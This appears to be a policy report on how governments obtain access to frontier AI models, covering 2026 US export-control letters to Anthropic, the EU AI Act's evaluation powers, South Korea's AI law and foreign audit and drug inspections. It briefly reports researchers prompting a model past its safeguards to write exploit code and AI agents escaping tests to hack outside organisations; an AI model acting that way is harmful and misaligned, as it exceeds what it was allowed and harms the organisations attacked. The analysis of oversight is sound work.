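An is-informed letter can change the second answer overnight. The Commerce Department uses these letters to tell one company privately, without public consultation, that it now needs a licence for a specific item or activity. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the department has used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China.

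### The letters to Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for cyber defence. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers then found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

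On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, ordered Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model to any country or giving it to "any 'foreign person' wherever located". He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

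Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the regulations allows the bureau to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

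The second ground is a weak basis for a worldwide ban because Britain and most other countries are not on the list. Commerce could reply that a Chinese intelligence officer might use the model through an account in London. That worry is reasonable for a product with anonymous customers but much weaker for a few AISI evaluators whose names the developer knows.

The two sides also disagreed about the danger. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit. An administration official told Axios' *Scoop* that the government had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told Congress that the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. S&P Global (2026) reported that he said CAISI does this kind of assessment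 for the department. CAISI, AISI's closest American partner, may therefore have contributed to a decision that excluded AISI.

A second letter, on 26 June, allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations without a licence. It also exempted those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Everyone else still needed a licence, and the controls on Fable 5 stayed in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

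Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, including for deemed exports. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Access to Mythos 5 remained narrower because Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on when its other partners, including those abroad, could have it.

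### What happened to AISI and other foreign bodies

AISI almost certainly lost access to both models in June, although neither it nor Anthropic appears to have confirmed this publicly. AISI had tested the models before their release. On 16 June a minister told the House of Lords that the models were now unavailable worldwide, and Westminster Brief's record of the debate does not mention an exemption for AISI. Anthropic would have needed a licence to give AISI access, because the order also covered foreign governments.

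Over the weekend of 13 and 14 June, straight after the order, the British government reportedly lobbied the White House to restore access. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that a source close to President Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of special treatment for Britain. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* adds that American officials indicated they were more likely to relax the controls for every country at once. The refusal came from anonymous sources, but no British exemption followed.

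The European Union was also affected. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes the EU as losing access to Mythos days after Anthropic had offered it. The EU probably lost the offer rather than access itself, because ENISA was still negotiating terms and didn't begin testing the model until September.

The letter of 26 June did not help either body, because all the approved organisations were American. For four days, a British engineer employed by an approved American company could use Mythos 5, while a British government evaluator could not. AISI was testing Mythos 5 again by August.

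### Why lawyers call the theory novel

Commerce had long treated the remote use of software as a service. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau said that a company does not export software by letting a foreigner use it over a network, as long as it transfers no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that companies have widely relied on these opinions and that they are still on the bureau's website.

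Using Fable 5 is much like using any other cloud service. The user sends a prompt and receives an answer, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Reddie describes what crosses the border as "access to capability rather than possession of technology". The June letter nevertheless treated this access as an export. According to Mayer Brown, this would be the first time Commerce had treated an AI model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

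A bill in Congress gives the critics some support. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the bureau control foreigners' remote use of American technology. Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the House apparently thought the bureau lacked that power. The bill is not conclusive, because legislators sometimes confirm a power an agency already has, and one chamber's opinion does not settle what an earlier statute means.

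Applying export controls to foreigners inside the United States is also difficult because a deemed export requires a "release". The bureau explained in 2016 that someone who sees an item briefly, or could potentially get access to the technology behind it, has not necessarily received a release. The technology has to be revealed to her. A chatbot's answer about French verbs, for example, does not reveal how the developer built the chatbot.

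Commerce's best reply is probably to point to distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to a very large number of questions. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model's ability, access starts to look like a slow transfer of the technology.

The Harvard essay responds by comparing a chatbot's answers to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Programmers produce object code by converting source code, which people can read. A skilled engineer can sometimes work back from object code to source code, yet the regulations expressly exclude object code from the deemed-export rule. If the possibility of reverse engineering does not make object code a deemed export, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chatbot's answers one.

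Rozenshtein finds the legal framework plausible on its face and suggests another legal argument. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Some cyberattack tools are controlled items, so a model's answer explaining how to build one might be controlled technology. This theory would cover dangerous answers but not every use of the model. To justify a complete ban, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not block the dangerous answers.

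Four members of the House, two from each party, also questioned the procedure in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked Lutnick whether he had followed the process in the 2018 Act, which requires consultation between agencies and public notice before Commerce identifies an emerging technology for control. Kessler later told Congress that is-informed letters need no review by other agencies. That explains the bureau's practice but does not settle whether the department could use such a letter to skip a step in the Act.

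Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. It asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside, according to The Next Web (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion accused the government of exceeding its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes. No ruling on the order's legality appears to be public, and the withdrawal may have left the court with nothing to decide.

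Commerce could therefore send a similar letter at any time. Kessler told Congress that developers now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not cooperate with the government before a release. A developer that thinks such a letter is unlawful still has to obey it or risk prosecution while a court considers the matter, and few would take that risk for a foreign evaluator.

### A British official at a desk in San Francisco

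Suppose AISI places a British citizen at a developer's office in San Francisco. The table applies the rules to her work, assuming that the developer has not published the material and that a new letter uses the wording of 12 June.

| What she does | Ordinary rules | A letter like that of 12 June |
|---|---|---|
| Sends prompts to the model and reads its answers | Probably no export, unless an answer contains controlled technology | Needs a licence |
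| Reads source code | A deemed export; needs a licence only if a control covers that code for Britain | Unclear, because the letter named the models and not the code used to train them |
| Works with the weights | Probably a deemed export, but probably no licence at present | Needs a licence |
| Reads training records or interviews engineers | A deemed export if she learns controlled technology | Unclear, for the same reason as source code |
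| Sends technical notes to London | An export if they contain controlled technology | Needs a licence if they contain part of the model |

Prompting a model is the easiest case under ordinary export rules, but cyber tests complicate it. If AISI asks a model to break into a simulated network, a successful run may produce working attack code. Under Rozenshtein's theory, that code could be controlled technology, so AISI would have the most trouble sending home its most alarming results.

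Source code is the clearest deemed export, because the rule names it. The developer's lawyers would have to classify each program before the evaluator read it. The regulations don't cover software that a developer has already published widely, so she could freely read an open-source testing tool.

In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule put the weights of some advanced models on the control list. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and stopped enforcing it. According to the Harvard essay, access to weights is probably a release of technology. But without an enforced control on weights, the developer probably needs no licence to let a British official work with them.

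Whether a foreign evaluator's access to model weights counts as a release could also depend on how she works with them. A glance at the weights is unlikely to count, because she would learn almost nothing from a screen full of numbers. The argument for a release is stronger if she can copy the weights or run her own analyses. A developer could argue that weights resemble object code, since people cannot read them and computers run them, but relying on that comparison would be risky because it is untested.

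Interviews need similar care, because people can release technology by talking. An engineer who tells the evaluator that a manager ignored a warning discloses no technology, but he may do so if he goes on to explain how the company's training method works. The evaluator could therefore study the company's decisions with little trouble from export law, but could face restrictions as soon as she asked for the technical reasons behind them.

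A letter would disrupt her work beyond the model it named. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns companies that the controls can reach foreign employees and contractors who use a restricted model indirectly, through internal tools. If the developer's document search runs on its newest model, she might lose access to that search on the day of the letter, even while studying an older model.

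The Commerce Department could quickly shut out a foreign evaluator by issuing an is-informed letter, which does not require formal approval from the State, Defense or Energy departments. She could apply for a licence to regain access, but those three departments would also review her application.

The letter of 26 June offers a simpler model. Before the placement began, Commerce could name AISI in a list of approved organisations and exempt its employees, as it did for American companies. A paper from the University of Surrey recommends that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. Such a guarantee would protect the evaluator only if it bound the Commerce Department, since a developer's promise cannot override a licence requirement.

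Even that would leave informal pressure. The White House's request in September to hold new models back from AISI involved no reported licence requirement.

### The security case against admitting her

The American government has good reasons to be careful about who gets access to these models. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. An administration official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own systems, perhaps within a few weeks. Every additional user also makes a leak more likely.

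Officials also feared that foreign intelligence services would obtain the model. *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (Global Government Forum, 2026), drawing on a Reuters account of the letter, names China and Russia as the countries of concern. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a report that a China-linked group had already accessed Mythos and might copy its abilities through distillation. That report had a single source, and Anthropic said officials had never raised the issue with it.

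An evaluator inside the company is a more valuable target than an ordinary customer. A hostile intelligence service could bribe or blackmail her, or break into her devices. If it obtained the model's weights, it could run the model without safeguards indefinitely, because nobody could recall the copy. It might also want to learn about an unfixed flaw in the safeguards, and a description of the flaw could be short enough for her to memorise.

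Britain itself could be a concern, even though it is an ally. AISI has ties to British intelligence, and allied governments keep some secrets from one another. A technique that a British official saw in San Francisco might help British intelligence with operations that the United States did not know about. Admitting the official would also make it harder to refuse other allies, whose security might be weaker.

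Clearances and supervised rooms partly address the security concern. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* lists vetting experts and controlling where they work among the reasonable arguments for giving people different levels of access. Vetting can uncover debts or foreign ties that would make an official easier to recruit. In a supervised room, she has no practical way to carry off the billions of numbers that make up the weights, and a cap on queries makes distillation much harder.

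None of this stops her from remembering a short secret. The United States would have to trust her with it, and trust the British government's promises about what it would do with her report.

Commerce does not seem to regard foreign nationality as a risk that cannot be overcome. It exempted Anthropic's foreign employees on 26 June, while most organisations still needed a licence, and some of those employees presumably have far more freedom inside the company than a supervised visitor would. The comparison is limited because they work for an American company that can dismiss them, while an AISI evaluator works for a foreign state.

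There is a strong security case against letting a foreign evaluator take a copy of the weights to London or see unfixed flaws in American government systems. The case against letting her question a model in a supervised room is much weaker. The letter of 12 June required a licence for all three.

Excluding evaluators also creates security risks. Chatham House argues that shutting out allied institutes weakens the evidence and trust that governments would need in a shared crisis. During the Lords debate, a peer said that AISI had found ways around both models' safeguards before their launch. The minister confirmed the testing but not the findings. If the peer was right, the order excluded evaluators who had been finding the kind of flaw that prompted it.

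## What can a regulator compel from a developer outside its territory?

The European Union can order an American developer to hand over documents and open its models to testing. If the developer refuses, the EU can fine it or shut its models out of the European market, but it cannot send officials into an office in San Francisco. The European Commission gained these powers over AI models in August 2026 and has used them to ask questions. Lawyers already disagree about whether the powers cover accidents during a developer's internal tests.

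### Which companies the AI Act covers

Article 2 of the EU AI Act, as given in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies the Act to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. A provider is a company or other body that develops a model, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name, even free of charge. The Act covers OpenAI because customers in Paris can use its models, even if it trains them entirely in the United States.

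The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 55 requires their providers to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

Article 54 requires a provider outside the Union to appoint an authorised representative there before putting a model on the market. The representative keeps the technical documentation for ten years and gives it to the AI Office on request. The representative must resign and inform the office if it believes the provider is breaking the Act. Open-source models are exempt unless they pose a systemic risk.

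The representative gives the Commission a contact in the EU. But the representative may be a law firm with no access to the model, so the Commission's ability to gain access depends on its power over the developer.

### From a written request to a ban

Suppose the Commission suspects that an American model can break into hospital networks. It would probably begin with Article 91, which lets it request the developer's technical documentation and any other information it needs to judge compliance. The request must give a reason and a deadline and warn of the fines for false or misleading answers.

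If the documents don't settle the question, the AI Office can test the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* requires the office to first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The office must also show either that the documents were insufficient or that it is investigating a systemic risk at EU level. An independent scientific panel can prompt such an investigation with a formal alert. These conditions suit a single investigation better than a permanent presence at a company that is not under suspicion.

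After the tests, Article 93 lets the Commission require the developer to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk that the evaluation found, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The developer can offer commitments instead, and the Commission can make them binding.

Article 101 sets the fines for breaking the Act, refusing information or model access, or ignoring a required measure. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company with a turnover of €50 billion could owe up to €1.5 billion, even if it earned little in Europe. The Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or reduce the fine.

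### What the Commission's testers can see

Article 92 mentions only interfaces, source code and "further appropriate technical means". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, gives a longer list. The Commission's decision may require:

- access through application programming interfaces (APIs), the connections through which software sends requests to a model
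- "internal access"
- the source code
- the model's weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using the model.

The European Commission can demand from any provider on the EU market as much access as the provider's own employees have, as long as the access suits the purpose of the evaluation. METR obtained roughly that much from Anthropic by negotiation, and OpenAI's evaluators have had to negotiate for less.

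To keep its test questions secret, the Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record its tests.

The regulation's access provisions cover elements of the model but do not mention interviews with engineers or the company's internal messages. It is unclear whether training records count as part of the model, though the Commission could ask for them separately under Article 91. The AI Office may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal testing and safeguards before requesting access. Even so, the Commission might obtain a model's weights without learning how managers responded to warnings about it.

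The list of what the Commission can access changed little during drafting. CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) reports that the March draft already included interfaces, source code, weights and hosting infrastructure. The final text gives developers at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, up from 14 in the draft.

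The regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, if there is initial evidence of a breach and an urgent risk of serious damage. These measures can include keeping a model off the market.

### Outside experts and trade secrets

The Commission can appoint independent experts to test a model on its behalf. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list drawn up after such a call, through public procurement, or directly from the scientific panel. A developer may object to an expert but has no veto.

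Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider their ties to AI companies, including contracts with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify an expert, but it makes some of the most experienced candidates harder to appoint. Apollo Research, for example, signed an agreement with OpenAI in November 2026. The Commission may have to choose between an evaluator who knows the developers' systems well and one who has never worked with them.

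Experts must keep what they learn confidential, and the Commission must check their security arrangements before it appoints them. The rules also limit what one developer can learn from another's documents. If the Commission's case against OpenAI relied on documents from Anthropic, OpenAI would need to know the evidence against it. The Commission could therefore show the full documents to outside lawyers and technical experts whom OpenAI had named in advance, but they could not pass the contents to the company. In exceptional cases, the Commission could withhold a document even from them.

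This protection has limits. If a developer fails to mark its secrets when asked, the Commission may treat the material as non-confidential. It can also disclose a secret over the developer's objection if an overriding interest justifies disclosure.

The Commission could examine a developer's weights on the developer's own servers, since the regulation does not require developers to send them to Brussels. This would reduce the risk of a leak. A developer might prefer to offer a supervised room at its headquarters, but Commission officials using such a room in San Francisco would probably still need the US government's consent.

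### Can officials enter the building?

Neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation gives the Commission a right to enter premises, inside or outside the Union. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, introduced a separate power of entry. That power concerns AI systems (products such as ChatGPT) rather than the models they run on.

The new provision, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a*, lets AI Office staff enter an operator's business premises "located in the Union", copy records, question employees and seal rooms. If the operator resists, national authorities must help, with the police if necessary. Where national law requires a court's permission, the AI Office must apply for it. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act* compares these powers to those in competition law, under which the Commission carries out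 surprise inspections of companies it suspects of running cartels.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the power covers systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, with exceptions for some regulated products and public uses. It also covers systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines. A company that refuses an inspection can face daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover until it complies.

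The AI Office could therefore inspect OpenAI's Dublin office in a case about ChatGPT, but not the company's headquarters in San Francisco. The engineers who trained the model might not work in Dublin, but staff there might be able to open files stored in California. Inspectors may examine relevant data stored on any medium, but the article does not specify whether that includes data on servers abroad.

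The power is much more useful against Mistral, which develops its models in Paris, than against the American companies whose models prompted most of the EU's concern. Even in Paris, inspectors would be there to investigate compliance, and the article does not provide for a long-term posting to follow a company's research.

### The first requests

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the AI Office could engage with developers only informally until 2 August 2026. Later that month, the Commission confirmed that it had sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). The Commission still declined to name the companies on 1 September, according to *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations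 à des dizaines d'entreprises* (Boursorama, 2026).

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, later said that about 10 companies with the most advanced models received questions about safety and about 20 received questions about copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The Commission also sent guidance on how outsiders should evaluate the models. dpa's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and several unnamed Chinese companies as recipients.

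The Commission then formally asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's hacks, in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and Anthropic's models broke into three organisations. It did so after finding the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission asked these questions in October and also asked whether the hacks had affected European organisations. The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). In early December, Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies.

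No compulsory evaluation of a model under Article 92 is publicly known, so the strongest access powers remain untested. Using them also requires skilled staff. The AI Office has about 125 employees, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act for the European Parliament, considers that far too few. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* earlier reported that only 40 people worked on AI safety.

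### Does the Act reach a model that escapes during testing?

The hacks happened during the companies' own tests, and Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market. According to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (14 October 2026), Benifei and three other members of the European Parliament warned that the current rules therefore leave Europeans "unprotected" during this phase.

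The Commission disagrees. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official said the Commission would not apply the rules to testing as such, but that the Act applies once a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market. The official gave the Hugging Face attack as an example.

This reading fits the text poorly, because the exemption depends on whether the model has reached the market, and Article 2(8) makes no exception for tests that go wrong. The reading does make practical sense, since a hacked company suffers the same damage whether or not the model was on sale.

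The Commission has a better argument under Article 55, which covers systemic risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. But Article 55 may apply only once the model itself is within the Act's scope, so the argument is strongest if the company was testing a model it already sold.

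The same argument could cover some unreleased versions. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat everything a developer builds on one large initial training run as a single model. If OpenAI had released one version and was testing an improved version from the same run, the Commission could argue the model was already on the market. A model from a new run would be harder to bring under the Act.

Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover even a model its developer never releases. Recital 97, in the Act's explanatory preamble, gives this view some support. The recital excludes a model used purely internally only if that use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. A developer that relied on an unreleased model to run its customer service might not qualify.

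No court has settled the question. If the companies are right, the Commission may be unable to compel access until a model is on the market, when training is largely over. An evaluator placed inside the developer by agreement could see a dangerous test while it was running.

### Why a developer might comply

The European Commission can make access to a model a condition of doing business in Europe, although EU officials cannot seize its weights in California. The developer's own staff then give the Commission's testers access, so no European official has to act on American soil.

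Whether a threat to market access works depends on how much the company would lose by complying. A developer that makes €3 billion a year in profit from European customers would have good reason to accept an evaluation through a secure connection if it cost €20 million in staff time. But if the Commission wanted a copy of the weights of its newest model, and the company saw a 5% chance of a leak that would cost it €80 billion, the expected loss would be €4 billion, more than a full year of European profit. The company would do better to keep that model out of Europe for a year and go on selling its older ones there.

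A developer is therefore more likely to withhold one model than to leave Europe altogether. Leaving makes sense mainly for a company that has few European customers or faces a demand that threatens its business everywhere.

Two Italian cases show that companies can react differently to a foreign regulator. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country, added privacy information and controls for users, and restored the service about four weeks later. In January 2025 the same authority questioned DeepSeek, which replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority then ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. Both cases concerned privacy law, and neither order required access to a model's internals, so they are only a rough guide to enforcing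 the AI Act.

If a company does leave, the Commission loses much of its leverage. It can still fine the company up to five years after a breach, but the fine is difficult to collect if the company has no assets in Europe, because American courts generally do not enforce foreign penalties. The danger to Europeans may remain, since a model that is not sold in Europe could still hack a European hospital.

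A developer's own government can also prevent it from complying. If the Commission demanded a model's weights while the US Commerce Department required a licence to export them, the company could not obey both without one. It would argue that its refusal of the Commission's demand was neither intentional nor negligent, and the Act has no rule for resolving such a conflict. An unnamed EU official admitted that export controls could again delay access, as they had with Mythos, according to an AFP report in The New Indian Express. Bloomberg notes that formal investigations could worsen relations with President Trump, who accuses the EU of targeting American technology companies.

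### South Korea's smaller penalties

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Like the EU's law, it reaches conduct abroad that affects the domestic market or users. Article 36 requires larger foreign AI companies with no address or office in Korea to appoint a domestic representative. Under the accompanying decree, a company is large enough if it meets any one of these thresholds:

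- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $700 million) in the previous year
- revenue of at least 10 billion won from AI services
- an average of at least one million Korean users a day.

The representative submits the results of the company's safety measures to the government. If the representative breaks the law while doing so, the Act treats the breach as the company's own.

Article 40 lets Korea's science ministry send officials into a company's offices to examine records, a power the EU lacks for AI models. The ministry can do this, or demand material, when it receives a complaint or suspects a breach of certain duties, including safety rules for AI systems trained with very large amounts of computing power. The territorial rule still applies, so Korean officials could inspect OpenAI's office in Seoul but would need American consent to do the same in San Francisco. Unlike the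 EU's implementing regulation, the article does not spell out access to weights or source code.

Korea's penalties are far weaker than the EU's. As enacted, the law sets a maximum fine of 30 million won, about $20,000, for failing to appoint a representative or disobeying an order to correct a breach. Refusing to hand over documents is not listed as grounds for a fine. The government also promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines.

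A large developer could treat such a fine as trivial. It would have more reason to worry about losing Korean customers, since OpenAI said in 2025 that South Korea had more paying ChatGPT subscribers than any country except the United States. But Korean law does not explicitly empower regulators to withdraw a general-purpose model from the market, as EU law does. The ministry can order a company to stop a breach, which might interrupt a service, but it would have difficulty using that power to obtain the weights of a model in California.

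## How do audit, medicines and financial regulators inspect firms abroad?

Regulators in other fields already send inspectors into companies abroad. American officials review the work of Chinese auditors and visit drug factories in India, and EU law provides for inspections of technology suppliers outside the Union. These inspectors cannot force entry, so they rely on the host government to agree or at least not object, and on the company wanting to keep doing business in the inspecting state's market. They also check companies against written standards, which AI evaluators mostly lack.

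### American inspectors and Chinese auditors

A company that sells shares on an American exchange must publish accounts that an outside auditor has checked. In 2002, after Enron collapsed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect those auditors, including foreign ones. Its inspectors pick some of an auditor's finished audits, read the working papers and question the staff who did the work. They then judge whether the auditor collected enough evidence to support its opinion of the accounts.

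According to *PCAOB Agreement with China on Audit Inspections and Investigations*, a fact sheet from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, more than 50 jurisdictions complied with the requirements of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) by August 2022, and only China and Hong Kong did not. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022) describes rules that China's securities regulator issued in 2009. The rules limited American access to audit documents on national security grounds and reserved most on-site inspection work for Chinese officials, so an auditor in Beijing could not obey American law without breaking Chinese law.

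Punishing the auditors did not solve this. In 2012 the SEC began proceedings against the Chinese affiliates of the five largest accounting firms for withholding documents. *US and Chinese regulators sign landmark agreement* (Sassi, Hung and Leung, 2022) traces a decade of stalemate to that case. Four of the firms settled in 2015 for $500,000 each. A memorandum the two sides signed in 2013, noted in Jones Day's *US and Chinese Regulators Sign Agreement on Access to Audit Materials* (2022), let the board request documents for individual investigations, but China still did not admit the board's inspectors.

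The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of 2020 shifted the penalty for refused inspections from auditors to their clients. If a foreign government's position prevented the board from fully inspecting an auditor for three years in a row, the SEC would ban trading in its clients' shares. Congress shortened the period to two years in December 2022. The law put hundreds of Chinese companies at risk of a trading ban, including Alibaba, and gave the Chinese government a reason to compromise, which fining an accounting firm had never done.

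China signed a protocol with the board on 26 August 2022. PCAOB's *Fact Sheet* (2022) lists three provisions that would together amount to complete access:

- The board alone chooses which firms and audits to inspect, without consulting Chinese authorities.
- Inspectors see complete working papers and can keep the information they need.
- Inspectors can interview everyone involved in an audit.

China's securities regulator gave a different account, saying that the Americans would receive working papers through Chinese officials, who would also take part in the interviews. Both accounts can be true, since inspectors can choose which files to see even if someone else hands them over. But an accountant may speak less freely about a state-owned client when an official of that state is in the room. An engineer at an American developer might be just as careful if CAISI staff sat in on her interview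 with a British evaluator.

The board tested the protocol at once. From September to November 2022, 32 of its staff spent nine weeks inspecting and investigating two firms, KPMG Huazhen and PwC Hong Kong (Sun, 2023). They worked in Hong Kong, although KPMG Huazhen has its headquarters in Beijing. The PCAOB reported that they reviewed eight audits, four at each firm, including audits of large state-owned companies and of companies in sensitive industries that China had previously kept from them.

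Inspectors found serious deficiencies in all four audits at KPMG Huazhen and in three of the four at PwC Hong Kong. A deficiency of this kind means that the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion, not that the client's accounts were false. In 2022 the board's staff expected to find such deficiencies in about 40% of the audits they reviewed across all firms. If the two Chinese firms had matched that rate, a random sample of eight audits would contain seven or more deficient ones less than 1% of the time. But the board looks for risky audits rather than choosing at random, so the result is better evidence about those eight audits than about Chinese auditing as a whole.

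In December 2022 the board decided that it had received complete access, which ended the immediate threat of removal for about 200 Chinese companies (Rappler, 2023). In a statement quoted by Going Concern, the board warned that its decision was not "a clean bill of health" for the auditors. The difference between access and approval matters for AI as well, because a developer could advertise the presence of government evaluators as if they had approved its models.

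The two firms inspected in 2022 audited 40% of the market of US-listed companies that use auditors in mainland China and Hong Kong. The board expected its inspections to cover 99% of that market by the end of 2023, according to Sun. In November 2023 it fined PwC's mainland and Hong Kong firms a combined $7 million after their staff shared answers to internal training tests. Reports dated 22 May 2025 include one on KPMG's Hong Kong firm (PCAOB (2025)), so inspections had continued well beyond the first round. If China obstructs the inspectors again, the board can still make a new finding against it, which would start the two-year count towards a trading ban.

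The same list of reports includes PKF Littlejohn, a British auditor. American inspectors already examine British firms on behalf of American investors, with the British government's cooperation. Britain could cite this if it asked the United States to admit AISI's evaluators. The argument is limited because British auditors submit to inspection in exchange for the right to audit companies listed in the United States, whereas OpenAI needs no comparable approval from AISI to sell its models in Britain.

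### American inspectors in foreign drug plants

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines for sale in the United States and inspects the plants that make them, many of which are in India and China. Its investigators can walk through the production areas, read batch and laboratory records, and question employees. They check whether the plant follows the rules on good manufacturing practice, such as those on cleaning, testing and record-keeping.

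A drug plant in India can turn FDA investigators away, but it will probably lose its American customers. Under a 2012 law, the FDA treats a drug as adulterated if its maker delays, denies or limits an inspection, and the agency can stop adulterated drugs at the American border. It therefore enforces its foreign inspections entirely on American soil, just as the European Commission can withhold access to the European market under the AI Act.

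A host government can limit inspections without formally refusing any, because it controls the inspectors' visas. The FDA opened an office in Beijing in 2008 and one in New Delhi soon afterwards, which put some staff closer to the plants. But China held up visas for additional inspectors until December 2013, when it agreed during a visit by Vice President Joe Biden to issue them. The United States could similarly keep British evaluators out of San Francisco by delaying their visas for months.

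#### Notice and surprise visits

The FDA said in 2025 that it carries out about 3,000 inspections a year abroad and 12,000 at home, across all the products it regulates. Cooley's *FDA Expands Unannounced Inspections at Foreign Manufacturing Facilities* (2025) reports that most surprise visits have been to domestic plants, while foreign plants have had up to 12 weeks' notice. US law does not require the FDA to give foreign plants any notice, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA announces expanded use of unannounced inspections at foreign manufacturing facilities*. The agency gave notice partly because investigators need visas, transport and often interpreters.

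Twelve weeks is long enough to repair equipment and rewrite records. The FDA therefore began a pilot programme of unannounced and short-notice visits in India in March 2022 and in China in July 2023. NSF's *US FDA* (2025) gives the numbers up to May 2024:

| Country | Pilot inspections | Unannounced | Share unannounced |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 114 | 94 | 82% |
| China | 28 | 16 | 57% |

These figures show that the agency can arrange surprise visits abroad, but not whether inspectors found more problems by arriving unannounced. Testing that would require comparing the results of announced and unannounced visits to similar plants.

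In late 2022, FDA investigators visited an Intas drug plant in India and found a truck full of shredded documents. They also learned that an employee had poured acid on some of the records. Intas stopped production. It had supplied about half of America's cisplatin, a common cancer drug, and hospitals soon ran short. The FDA has exempted some medicines from import bans to prevent such shortages. A state that bans a foreign product to punish its maker also harms its own people if they depend on it. A government that banned the best AI model for cyber defence would face the same problem.

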